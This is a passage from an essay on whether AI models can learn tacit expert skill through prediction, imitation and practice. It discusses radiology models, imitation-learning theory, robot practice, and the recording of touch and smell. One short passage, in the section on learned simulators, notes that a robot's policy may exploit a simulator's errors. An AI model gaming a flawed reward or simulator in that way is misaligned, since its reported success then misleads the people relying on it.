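None of the participants had tasted the food, so the model learnt what people expect from the look of a dish. Those expectations could be wrong, and more ratings of the same kind would not correct them. Ishraq and colleagues cite research which concluded that ordinary colour photographs are not enough to predict sweetness. A camera doesn't detect sugar, so even a better model could judge sweetness only from visible features that go with it.

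### Why a gap remains

When a model misses a cue that is in the image, the cause could be a shortage of training examples. There are billions of photographs of cats and dogs, but few scans of a rare disease, and fewer still with a confirmed diagnosis. The extra training on food ratings raised the correlation from 0.21 to 0.37 with only 2,185 pictures, which suggests that a modest number of suitable examples can help.

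Harrison.Rad 1.5, a model built for radiology, provides some further support. Its developer's press release, *Harrison.ai Releases Harrison.Rad 1.5, a Radiology Foundation Model* (2026), says the company trained it on 6 million studies. The model had a median score of 86.5 on a British radiology exam with an average pass mark of 73.2, and none of the other models the company tested passed. However, the company was testing its own product, and the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* describes the pass mark more cautiously as a simulated standard.

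Specialised training doesn't guarantee a good result, however. The Decoder reports that models trained specifically for medicine did badly on RadLE 2.0. They gave a diagnosis for almost every case and were often wrong.

Another possible cause is that models lose the cue before they start to reason about it. Many of them shrink an image or divide it into patches, then turn each patch into a list of numbers. If a program shrinks a scan from 2,500 pixels across to 500, a fracture three pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel. More reasoning could not restore the lost detail, which would fit the finding that GPT-5 did no better at a higher reasoning setting.

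A study of chest images seems to support this explanation. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it received descriptions written by radiologists, while GPT-4o was right in only 27% when it received the images themselves. But GPT-5 is a much stronger model, so the difference in input can't explain the whole gap. The radiologists had also already done much of the expert work by deciding which features were worth mentioning.

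The training objective may also be at fault. A model trained to predict reports can lower its loss considerably by learning which diseases are common and where they usually occur, before it learns to find them in a particular patient. Researchers in Hyderabad looked for signs of this in four chest X-ray models by comparing the areas the models attended to with the areas radiologists had marked. In typical cases, the models' attention was no more accurate than a template of where the disease usually appears, according to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), a Russian report on the study. Two of the models did better than the template when the disease was in an unusual place, so they were using the image to some extent.

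It's hard to be sure what such maps of attention mean. The New Indian Express' *What AI sees in an X-ray may not be what doctors see* reports that the models became worse at locating disease when the researchers withheld information about the diagnosis. The lead researcher suggested the models might diagnose first and then place the map to match. Two radiologists preferred a model whose maps overlapped less with the marked areas, perhaps because doctors also want to see the area around an abnormality.

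These explanations can all be partly true, and the studies don't separate them. Separating them would require training the same network on the same scans with different objectives. Even the gloss study didn't quite do this, because its two networks trained on the same pictures but differed in design. The best score on the same 50 images from Radiology's Last Exam rose by more than 20 percentage points in about three months, so multimodal models probably hadn't reached a fundamental limit in 2025. The scores don't show whether the improvement came from more data, better handling of images or a change in training.

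Better encoding and more scans would not solve every problem with the training objective. If radiologists regularly overlook a certain kind of tumour, a model that learns only from their reports will learn to overlook it too. If the training data also included the patients' later biopsy results, detecting the tumours that radiologists missed would improve the model's predictions.

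## What does feedback from acting add to prediction?

Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose scans look suspicious. If radiologists regularly overlook a certain kind of tumour, few of the patients who have it will get a biopsy soon after the scan, so even an archive that includes outcomes will lack biopsy results for many of the cases the radiologists got wrong. To get those results, somebody would have to biopsy patients whom radiologists normally send home. A model trained only to predict the archive can't order those biopsies and see the results.

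### Sutton's case against imitation

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks imitating people is the wrong place to start. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitation can make a system competent at many things but probably can't take it beyond human ability in important fields, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet.

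Silver and Sutton argue that having experts rate a model's answers doesn't remove this limit. An expert who reads a cake recipe and gives it a high score rewards the model for matching the expert's expectations. Someone who eats the cake can report whether it tasted good. Silver and Sutton call the eater's report a grounded reward, because it measures the result of following the model's advice. They point out that a system trained on the expert answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in terms of spirits, and that people got past such ideas by running experiments.

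Their main example is AlphaProof, a program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by trying out steps in a system that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Sutton goes further in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. He says that a language model learns what a person did in a situation, but not whether it was a good thing to do, and that it can predict what people would say but not what will happen. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that earns reward, so a system can use reward to check its beliefs about what to do. Sutton thinks language models have no such ground truth.

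Patel replied that the next token is a ground truth, since the model predicts it and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Sutton answered that the next token is only what the model should say, not how the world responds.

I think the answer depends on what the record contains. If the next item in a file is a biopsy result, or the next frame of a film shows a dent in dough, a model that learns to predict it is learning about the world. Sutton's claim fits ordinary text better, and it is right about any action that nobody in the record took.

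Patel also argued that imitation gives later learning its starting point, because a model can only learn from success if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and only one of ten possible actions is right at each step. A model choosing at random would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, so it would almost never receive a reward for finishing. A model that has learnt from people to choose correctly 90% of the time would finish about 12% of its attempts (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

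Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, perhaps because researchers get locked into that approach. AlphaProof seems to support Patel, since it started from human proofs. But Sutton regards mathematics as a special case, because a computer can work out the consequences of a step in a proof but has to learn those of an action in the physical world.

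In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described imitation as reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token. The comparison leaves out an important difference, which is that when a model acts, its mistakes change what it has to deal with next. In imitation training, a model that predicts the wrong word still receives the next word of the human's text, so its mistake has no such effect.

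### Mistakes that lead somewhere new

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, work out how much damage this can do. Suppose a model imitates an expert for T steps, and in the situations the expert gets into, it chooses a different action with probability ε. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The model's total cost is then at most

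(expert's cost) + T²ε.

T is squared because the model has about T chances to make a first mistake, and each mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation where it may get all the remaining steps wrong. With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound allows an added loss of up to 100² × 0.01 = 100. Each step can lose at most 1, so 100 is the worst possible total and the bound guarantees nothing.

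Most tasks are not so unforgiving. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before, and where the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / 4ε + 1/2.

For the same ε and T, this comes to about 29 mistakes if every slip reverses all the learner's answers until its next slip. The learner makes only one mistake per hundred when someone supplies the correct previous item, but about 29 when it relies on its own previous answer.

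Their remedy, called DAgger, is to let the model act and ask the expert what to do in the situations it gets into. The model then trains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats. The bound becomes

(expert's cost) + uTε + a constant,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert can put things right almost at once, u is about 1, and the added cost is around 100 × 0.01 = 1, plus the constant.

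The comparison between 100 and 1 depends on several assumptions. For DAgger, ε is the error rate in situations the learner gets into. These may be harder than the expert's, so it may be difficult to get ε down to 0.01. The expert has to label whatever situations come up, over a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT. The proof also needs a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which deep networks don't have. If a single mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100.

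Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. When a model trained only on a human expert's laps, more laps did not reduce its falls, because the laps were all much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. In a Super Mario game, a model trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert (a planning program) always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger added these situations to the training data, and the model learnt to get unstuck.

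The benefit was much smaller in a test of reading handwritten words letter by letter, where a wrong guess affects only one of the clues to the next letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

A skilled baker's log would have the same gap as the expert's laps. If the baker never leaves dough too long, the log won't show what to do when someone else does.

More recent theory is kinder to plain imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses imitators trained with the logarithmic loss, which language models also use, on an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the learner's complete runs and the expert's, measured as a squared Hellinger distance, is at most

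2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| is the number of policies (rules for choosing actions) that the learner selects from. The length of a run doesn't appear in the formula.

This is consistent with the bound from Ross and colleagues, which takes the error rate as given. Longer runs contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate should fall as runs get longer, if their number stays the same. Enough recordings can therefore keep errors from compounding, provided that the learner's possible policies include one that does what the expert does. That condition fails if the expert responded to a cue that the learner doesn't receive.

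### When the imitator can't see the cue

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes a model that learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the light is on, which makes its predictions accurate but treats an effect of braking as its cause.

Suppose the recording has ten frames a second, and in one minute the driver brakes once, for two seconds. The dashboard light is already on for 19 of the 20 braking frames. A model that brakes whenever the light is on makes only two errors in 600 frames, one when the braking starts and one just after it ends. But when the model drives, the light never comes on, because nobody has braked, so the car never stops. A model that couldn't see the dashboard would have had to learn from the road when to brake.

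Researchers disagree about how to explain this failure. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes such cases to the difference between the situations in the recordings and the ones the learner gets into, and proposes measuring and correcting for that difference. However, it accepts that if the learner can't observe what caused the expert's action, imitation can fail even with unlimited data. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard that made the driver brake as a hidden cause of this kind.

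*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes another error, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In its example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model trained on recordings of the expert doesn't know, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts that the box contains the prize, because in the recordings the chosen box always did.

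The same thing can happen with the baker. As before, half the batches are ready, and the baker judges 95% of both kinds correctly. Suppose that a loaf turns out well only if the dough was ready, and that the log records the baker's decisions and how the loaves turned out. Among the batches the baker baked, the share that were ready is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

A model that can't feel the dough but has learnt the log perfectly will imitate the baker by baking half the batches, chosen at random. Each time it bakes one, it will predict a 95% chance of a good loaf, but only half its loaves will be good.

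The baker's decision to bake was evidence about the dough because the baker had pressed it. A model that hasn't pressed the dough should still give it a 50% chance of being ready after deciding to bake. Ortega and colleagues achieve this by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so they don't count as evidence about anything that came before. What happens afterwards still counts, so a dense loaf would be a good reason to conclude that the dough wasn't ready.

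Applying this correction requires knowing what causes what. If the action were warming the dough, and warming made it ready, the model should change its prediction. The problem also disappears if the model receives the cue, since it then has the same information about the dough as the baker had.

Practice can correct the error even if the model has no theory of causes. Suppose the log also includes the model's own batches, labeled as its own. A model trained to predict that log will learn that about 50% of its own loaves are good. Its probabilities will then be calibrated, but it still won't be able to tell which batches are ready. To learn that, it needs some way to press the dough and sense how it responds.

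### A robot that practises

The company Physical Intelligence has tried training a robot on its own attempts at difficult household and factory jobs. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, started with a model that receives camera images and an instruction and controls two robot arms. It had already trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They then repeated the following steps:

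1. The robot attempts a task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict from the images how many steps remain until the task is finished. Failed attempts count as having a very large number of steps left.
3. The second network's predictions show which actions helped. If it predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300, the robot has done 100 steps' worth of work in 50, so the advantage of those actions is +50.
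4. The first model trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in front of the actions. The label is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and always positive for a person's corrections. When the robot works, it always gets the positive label.

The second network has to learn a perceptual skill of its own. People recorded only how each attempt ended, but in the examples Amin and colleagues show, the network's estimate of the remaining steps rises when the robot makes a mistake partway through. So a network can learn what a mistake looks like without anyone describing it or marking when it happened.

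| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more successes an hour |
| Assembling boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts, plus 360 with corrections | Twice as many successes an hour |
| Folding button-up shirts; making espresso | Attempts and corrections | More than twice as many successes an hour, about half as many failures |
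| Folding a T-shirt with the collar up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

The first three rows compare the model after practice with the same model before practice, when it had already trained on demonstrations of the task. For the last row, Amin and colleagues laid the shirt out in a way that the earlier version often folded wrongly. This test is the clearest evidence that practice can remove a particular mistake without new demonstrations.

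Corrections and practice helped the robot in different ways. Amin and colleagues think corrections mainly help with big mistakes, because a person taking over is disruptive and doesn't teach the robot to work faster. When they applied two other reinforcement learning methods to the same practice data for T-shirts and shorts, the robot completed far fewer tasks an hour than with their own method, so the extra data alone was not enough.

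The company ran these tests itself. The tasks mix perception with movement, so a robot may fold faster because it has learnt to see the state of the shirt better or because it moves its arms more efficiently. Amin and colleagues also didn't compare practice with an equal amount of extra demonstrations, which might have improved performance too.

The robot could practise more cheaply in a learned simulator, a model that predicts what its actions would do. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of robot learning, warns that the robot's policy may exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose 100 ways of folding a shirt all succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimates of their success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will typically be about 75%, but the real robot will still fail half the time when it folds the shirt that way. *Physical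 AI* concludes that simulators can help to compare options and supplement the training data, but can't replace measuring what happens on a real robot.

### Rewards for reading a scan

Reinforcement learning can also train a model to interpret images. The model examines a scan, reasons in words and gives a diagnosis. A program then rewards it if the diagnosis matches the biopsy.

A right-or-wrong reward usually carries less information than the correct label. If there are 50 equally likely diagnoses, being told the right one gives log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. Being told only whether a random guess was right gives about 0.14 bits on average, because the guess is nearly always wrong, which leaves 49 possibilities. The reward is as informative as the label only when there are two possible answers, as there were for the pigeons. The rewards also add no information about disease to the archive, because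 it already contained the biopsy results.

But rewards can teach steps that nobody recorded. Suppose a model can enlarge parts of a scan before it answers. The archive contains the radiologists' diagnoses but not where they looked, so the model can't learn where to look by imitating them. If enlarging the pancreas leads to correct diagnoses more often than enlarging the liver, rewarding correct diagnoses will make the model enlarge the pancreas more often. Biederman lacked this kind of knowledge when he had 18 correctly labelled pictures of chick vents but didn't know which part of the picture mattered.

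Learning from feedback works only if the model is sometimes right. In one common version, the model makes several attempts at the same question, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that scored better than the others. If a model has a 30% chance of diagnosing a scan correctly, at least one of eight independent attempts will be right 94% of the time. If its chance is 1%, this falls to about 8%, so for most such scans the training has no correct answer to reinforce.

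A correct diagnosis can also come from a bad habit, such as naming the most common disease for a symptom without looking carefully at the scan. Training on rewards has this problem, as does training on labels.

### New information or better selection

In the robot experiment, the retraining step mostly selects among things the robot already does. Asking for actions with a positive advantage changes the probability of each action to something proportional to

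(its old probability) × (the chance that its advantage is positive).

Suppose the robot folds a collar the right way 20% of the time, and that the advantage is positive for 90% of these folds and 30% of the others. The new probability of folding it the right way is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%.

If a second round used only the newest attempts and the other figures stayed the same, this would rise to about 69%. But if the robot had never folded a collar the right way, both the old and new probabilities would be zero. A person could take over and supply the missing action. Otherwise, the robot would have to find it by chance, and Amin and colleagues say their method does little to explore beyond the random variation in the robot's behaviour.

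However, the 90% and 30% are new information that the demonstrations couldn't have supplied, because these figures depend on what happens when this robot tries each fold. The attempts also include situations that no demonstrator got into, such as when Mario was stuck against an obstacle. So practice does both, and how much new information it provides depends on whether the results of the model's actions were already on record.

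This also explains how a system can learn to avoid the losing move that most of the players made in the chess example. A model that plays the move and loses gets evidence against it. Silver and Sutton note that AlphaZero, which learnt by playing against itself, discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

Feedback can improve a system that has nothing at stake. The robot lost nothing when it folded a shirt badly, but it improved because the failures changed its later training. Having something at stake may well make people more attentive, though, and a reader commenting on an article at Understanding AI argued that a practitioner's hunches deserve trust because the practitioner has suffered the consequences of the wrong ones, whereas a language model in the middle of a conversation has nothing at stake. The reader has identified a real limitation, since a model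 whose weights stay fixed during use doesn't learn from its mistakes in the lasting way that a practitioner does.

π∗0.6 blurs the line between prediction and reinforcement learning. Its second network learns by predicting how attempts will turn out, and the first learns to reproduce recorded actions. Nevertheless, a model trained this way is no longer trained only to predict, because its own choices produced part of the data and its training favours the choices that worked. The same caution applies to test scores for chatbots like GPT-5, which also had reinforcement learning after their training in prediction. If such a model learns to read scans as well as a radiologist, that alone won't show that prediction was enough.

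## What if neither the cue nor the outcome was recorded?

The shirt-folding robot could learn from practice because its cameras recorded the shirt and people noted whether each attempt had worked. Many human judgements leave much less data. A clinician walks past a bed, feels uneasy about the patient and orders another test. There may be no record of what she noticed, and the hospital may never find out whether she was right.

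deadneurons takes up such judgements in a sequel to the essay on tacit skill, which separates open-world problems, where nobody can list the possible situations beforehand, from closed-world ones such as chess, where the rules fix what can happen. The sequel's examples are a clinician who senses that a patient is sicker than the chart suggests, and an engineer who decides how to divide up a system. The claim is that current training can't reach such judgements, because the relevant facts lie outside any recording and the outcomes are late, ambiguous and rare.

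These obstacles don't always occur together. The clinician's patient usually gets better or worse within days, and the chart records which, so the main thing missing from the record is how the patient looked. Much of what the engineer considers is already on a computer, but it may take years to find out whether the system was divided well. Being unable to list the situations may matter less than it seems, because nobody can list the sentences people might write either, and language models handle new ones by using what they share with old ones.

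### The doctor who read a tremor

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott tells a story about a physician around 1900 who was extraordinarily good at diagnosing early syphilis. Laboratory tests kept confirming his diagnoses, but he couldn't explain how he made them. After watching him for weeks, two colleagues worked out that he was responding, without knowing it, to a slight tremor in his patients' eyes.

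No interview would have revealed this, since the doctor didn't know it himself. But other people could see the tremor after watching long enough, and the laboratory supplied the outcomes, so only a film of the patients was missing.

Whether a film would have captured the tremor depends on where the camera was pointing. An eyeball has a radius of about 12 mm, so if it turns by one degree, the pupil moves about 0.2 mm. In a film 1,920 pixels wide, that movement would look like this:

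| What the picture shows | Width of the scene | Movement of the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| The consulting room | 3 m | 0.13 pixels |
| The patient's head and shoulders | 50 cm | 0.8 pixels |
| Both eyes | 10 cm | 4 pixels |

The camera also has to take more than two frames for each back-and-forth movement, so at 25 frames a second it would misrecord any tremor faster than about 12 movements a second. With close-up film and the test results, a network could probably have learnt the cue, much as Poplin's network learnt to tell men's retinas from women's. Film of the whole room would have contained very little information about the cue. Before the colleagues made their discovery, the hospital had no particular reason to film the eyes.

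A high success rate doesn't prove that a doctor has this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about another physician of the period, who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them. A model trained on film of his rounds might have predicted typhoid very well by using which patients' tongues he touched.

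### Touch

Cameras and microphones don't record touch or smell. Rodney Brooks, who has built humanoid robots since the 1990s, argues in his 2025 essay *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that companies will therefore fail to teach robots manual skills by showing them video of people's hands. One company he criticizes is Tesla, whose workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do chores such as folding T-shirts.

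His argument starts from three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. People had already spent a long time learning to record each kind of material for others. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs, and speech recognition systems start from a signal processed in much the same way. Nobody has a comparable way to capture touch, store it and play it back to someone else.

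This explains why there is no large archive of touch, but it doesn't show that a robot needs one. Brooks bases that claim on studies of the human hand. The hairless skin of one hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some of these receptors detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip.

He also describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are numb. She makes many failed attempts to take a match from the box, can't pick up one that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

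She does eventually light the match, though, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. She had presumably had little practice with numb fingertips, whereas a robot without touch can train that way from the start.

### Seeing a force

Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the limits of robots without a sense of touch. In September 2025, Holson published 15 household challenges that he expected to require better hardware. One was to turn a key in a lock, which he described in IEEE Spectrum as requiring "high-precision forceful interaction".

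Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that within months Physical Intelligence, the company behind the shirt-folding robot, had completed 11 of the 15 tasks, including the key and spreading peanut butter. Holson learnt on a visit that the robots had no force sensors, and says he "wildly underestimated" what cameras could do. A camera on the robot's wrist shows the rubber on its fingers bending and the bread squashing under the knife, and the model infers the forces from those images.

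A rough calculation suggests how far this can go. The force on a piece of rubber is approximately

force = stiffness × how far it bends.

If bending the rubber by 1 mm takes 2 newtons, and each pixel covers 0.1 mm, a movement of one pixel corresponds to 0.2 newtons, or the weight of about 20 grams. That is probably precise enough for peanut butter but too coarse for a match that is starting to slip. Softer rubber would help, because a smaller force would bend it visibly. But a camera can't detect a force that doesn't change the picture, and it can't detect that dough is cold.

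Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives an average success rate of 52%, which is more modest than "11 of 15" suggests. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data, but the model had already trained on a great deal of robot data. An ordinary vision-language model given the same extra training failed every task. Holson also warns that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail.

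These results count against the view that such tasks need a sense of touch. They don't show that film of people is enough, because the robot learnt from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task many times, so the data included the exact movements of its arms. Physical Intelligence has described some transfer from film of people to robot tasks, which emerges as its models grow. This would weaken Brooks's claim further if it extends to delicate work.

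Other researchers are trying to record touch directly. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed parallel to the wearer's own hand and about 10 cm away. When the wearer bends a finger, the robot's finger bends too. Touch sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record the contact, while the wearer feels resistance at the joints. The system stores each movement with its touch readings.

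The sensors record what the robot hand touches, which is useful because a robot working alone would get the same kind of signal. But they don't record what the person's skin would have felt. A baker who pressed dough with this device would feel only some resistance in the finger joints, and might judge the dough less accurately than with a bare thumb. The recorded decisions could then be less skilled than the ones we want a model to learn.

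### Smell

Smell seems even harder to record. A sound's frequency largely determines its pitch, but odours have no comparable scale. Two molecules with nearly the same structure can smell quite different, and dissimilar ones can smell alike.

Lee, Mayhew and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, trained a network to predict how a molecule smells. They used about 5,000 molecules from two perfumery databases, with each molecule labelled with words such as "creamy" or "grassy". The network received each molecule as a graph of its atoms and bonds, and learnt to predict the labels. In doing so, it built a map on which molecules with similar smells tend to lie close together.

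To test the network, Lee and colleagues bought 400 molecules it had never trained on. At least 15 trained panellists smelled each one twice and rated how well each of 55 words described its smell. The team dropped 77, mostly because the smell was too weak or the sample was contaminated, which left 323.

People disagree about smells, so the standard was the panel's average rating. For each molecule, Lee and colleagues compared the network with the median panellist, the one who ranked in the middle for agreement with that average. The network came closer to the average for 53% of molecules, and an older method trained on the same data did so for 41%. The panellists could smell the samples, whereas the network had only the structure of the molecule named on the label.

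Contamination sometimes made that label misleading. Lee and colleagues analysed 50 of the samples and found that contaminants caused the smell in 15 of them and contributed heavily to it in another five. One sample that the panel called buttery smelled that way because it contained traces of diacetyl, which smells of butter. Some of the network's apparent mistakes may therefore have been correct predictions of how the pure substance smells.

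A harder test used 41 sets of three molecules in which the pair with more similar structures smelled less alike. The network identified the pair that smelled alike in 50% of the sets, and the older method in 19%. Guessing would also give 50%, so this is weak evidence that the network had learned to judge such cases. But it chose the structurally similar pair much less often than the older method did.

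The network did worst on musk, a smell shared by at least five structurally different classes of molecule. It predicts the average person's perception and doesn't account for concentration or mixtures. Google funded the work, and several of the researchers own part of Osmo, which is commercialising it. A follow-up study, *Metabolic activity organizes olfactory representations*, reports that the same map predicts receptor, nerve and behavioural responses to odours in many other species.

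This network wasn't a next-token predictor, but its data could be stored as text. It never received a recording of a smell, only descriptions of molecules paired with people's words for how they smelled. That was enough for it to predict the average description of a new molecule about as well as a typical panellist could. So a model may not need a sense if the record describes what stimulates that sense.

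A baker's log doesn't do that. The smell of fermenting dough comes from a mixture whose proportions change by the hour, and someone would have to measure what was in the air before a model could use it. People also have to smell the odorants and rate them. Lee and colleagues used their map to plot about 500,000 possible odorants that nobody has described, and estimated that their panel would need about 70 person-years of continuous smelling to rate them all.

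### Outcomes that more sensors won't supply

A hospital could put a camera over every bed and record how each patient looked before getting worse. If a complication affects one patient in 10,000, a hospital with 20,000 patients a year will record two cases a year. It takes about 25 cases to estimate how often a certain look precedes the complication with a standard error of 10 percentage points, so the hospital would need more than 12 years. Fifty such hospitals could collect that many cases in three months by pooling their recordings.

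A clinician who treats 1,000 patients a year will see this complication about three times in a 30-year career. With so few cases, she hardly meets Kahneman and Klein's condition that an expert must have had a chance to learn the regularities. If she claims a special instinct for this complication, we have little reason to trust it.

She might still be right to worry about a patient who is about to develop the complication, because the patient may look like other very sick people, and she has seen thousands of them. People in the stripe experiments similarly used features they had learnt on easy trials to do better on hard ones. A model trained on enough film of ordinary illness could use such resemblances too. Both would have little evidence to use if the complication looked unlike anything she had seen or the model had been trained on.

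Successful treatment can also hide the evidence that the clinician was right. Suppose she worries about 100 patients, of whom 60 would get worse without treatment. She treats all 100, and the treatment keeps 45 of the 60 from getting worse. The record then shows only 15 of the 100 getting worse. If 15% of her other patients also get worse, a model trained on the films and outcomes will learn no link between the look that worried her and getting worse.

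Recording the treatment doesn't solve this if the clinician treats everyone who has that look, because there are then no untreated patients with the look to compare them with. The clinician also can't tell, among the 85 patients who do well, the 45 she saved from the 40 who never needed her help.

A test can sometimes separate them. If she orders a blood test before treating the patient, it may show within the hour how sick the patient already was, and the result goes into the chart. Many hunches in a hospital probably lead to a test of this sort, so their outcomes are recorded more often than the open-world argument suggests.

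### Skill that nobody could have learnt

The engineer's judgement is harder to check. Suppose he designs 20 large systems in a career and divides 14 of them well. If each design had an even chance of turning out well by luck, he would do at least this well about 6% of the time. In a company with 100 such engineers, none of them skilled, about six would do as well or better, and people might admire them all for their judgement.

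Even judging whether a design is good is difficult. A system may fail because the market changed, or survive because a talented team kept repairing it. Nobody builds the same system a second time with the parts divided differently, so neither the engineer nor a model can compare the chosen design with the rejected one.

If that were all the feedback he got, we should doubt that he learnt much from it. Where an expert never finds out the outcomes, a model may fail to acquire the expert's skill because the expert has confidence and a reputation but no skill. In the open-world argument, the skill is usually assumed to exist, and the question is whether a machine can acquire it.

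But the engineer also gets smaller and quicker results. Suppose a client asks for a change a month after he divides the system. A programmer may need to alter only one part if the division was good, but five parts may break if it was bad. A large system goes through hundreds of such changes a year, and software teams usually store each one with its date and the files it changed. So the engineer could have learnt a real skill from these results, and a model could learn from many of them too.

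The stored history is still incomplete. Hieu, the software lead in Commoncog's article, left room in his design for the client to change the inventory interface. If something the client said in a meeting made him suspect this would happen, the history would contain his decision, and perhaps the later change, but not the client's remark.

### Outcomes that only the expert sees

At 20 batches a day, 250 days a year, the baker has pressed about 100,000 batches of dough in 20 years. He has cut open many of the loaves and eaten some of them. Because this feedback was plentiful, prompt and accurate, we should expect his skill to be real. But if his log records only when each batch went into the oven, it leaves out both how the dough felt and how the bread turned out.

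I think this part of the sceptical claim is right. Experts learn from thousands of everyday outcomes that nobody writes down, because nobody has any use for a record of them. A nurse adjusts a pillow, sees the patient's breathing ease, and doesn't mention it in the notes. A teacher changes an explanation halfway through because a child looks lost, and sees at once whether the new one works.

Some of this may still reach a model through experts' decisions and passing remarks, but the state of the next batch of dough won't.

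The baker's judgement could in principle be recorded, but someone would have to decide it was worth the trouble. In a hospital or classroom, they would also need permission to film.

Checking that the baker's skill is real would be much easier than teaching it to a model. In one day, he could press 20 batches and write down whether each was ready, and an assistant could bake each one immediately, whatever he had written. If half the batches were ready, someone guessing would get at least 19 right about once in 50,000 days. The engineer needs a whole career to produce 20 results, and they would still be ambiguous. The baker's verdicts and the resulting loaves could show that he knows something, but to learn it, a model would also need a recording of the dough.
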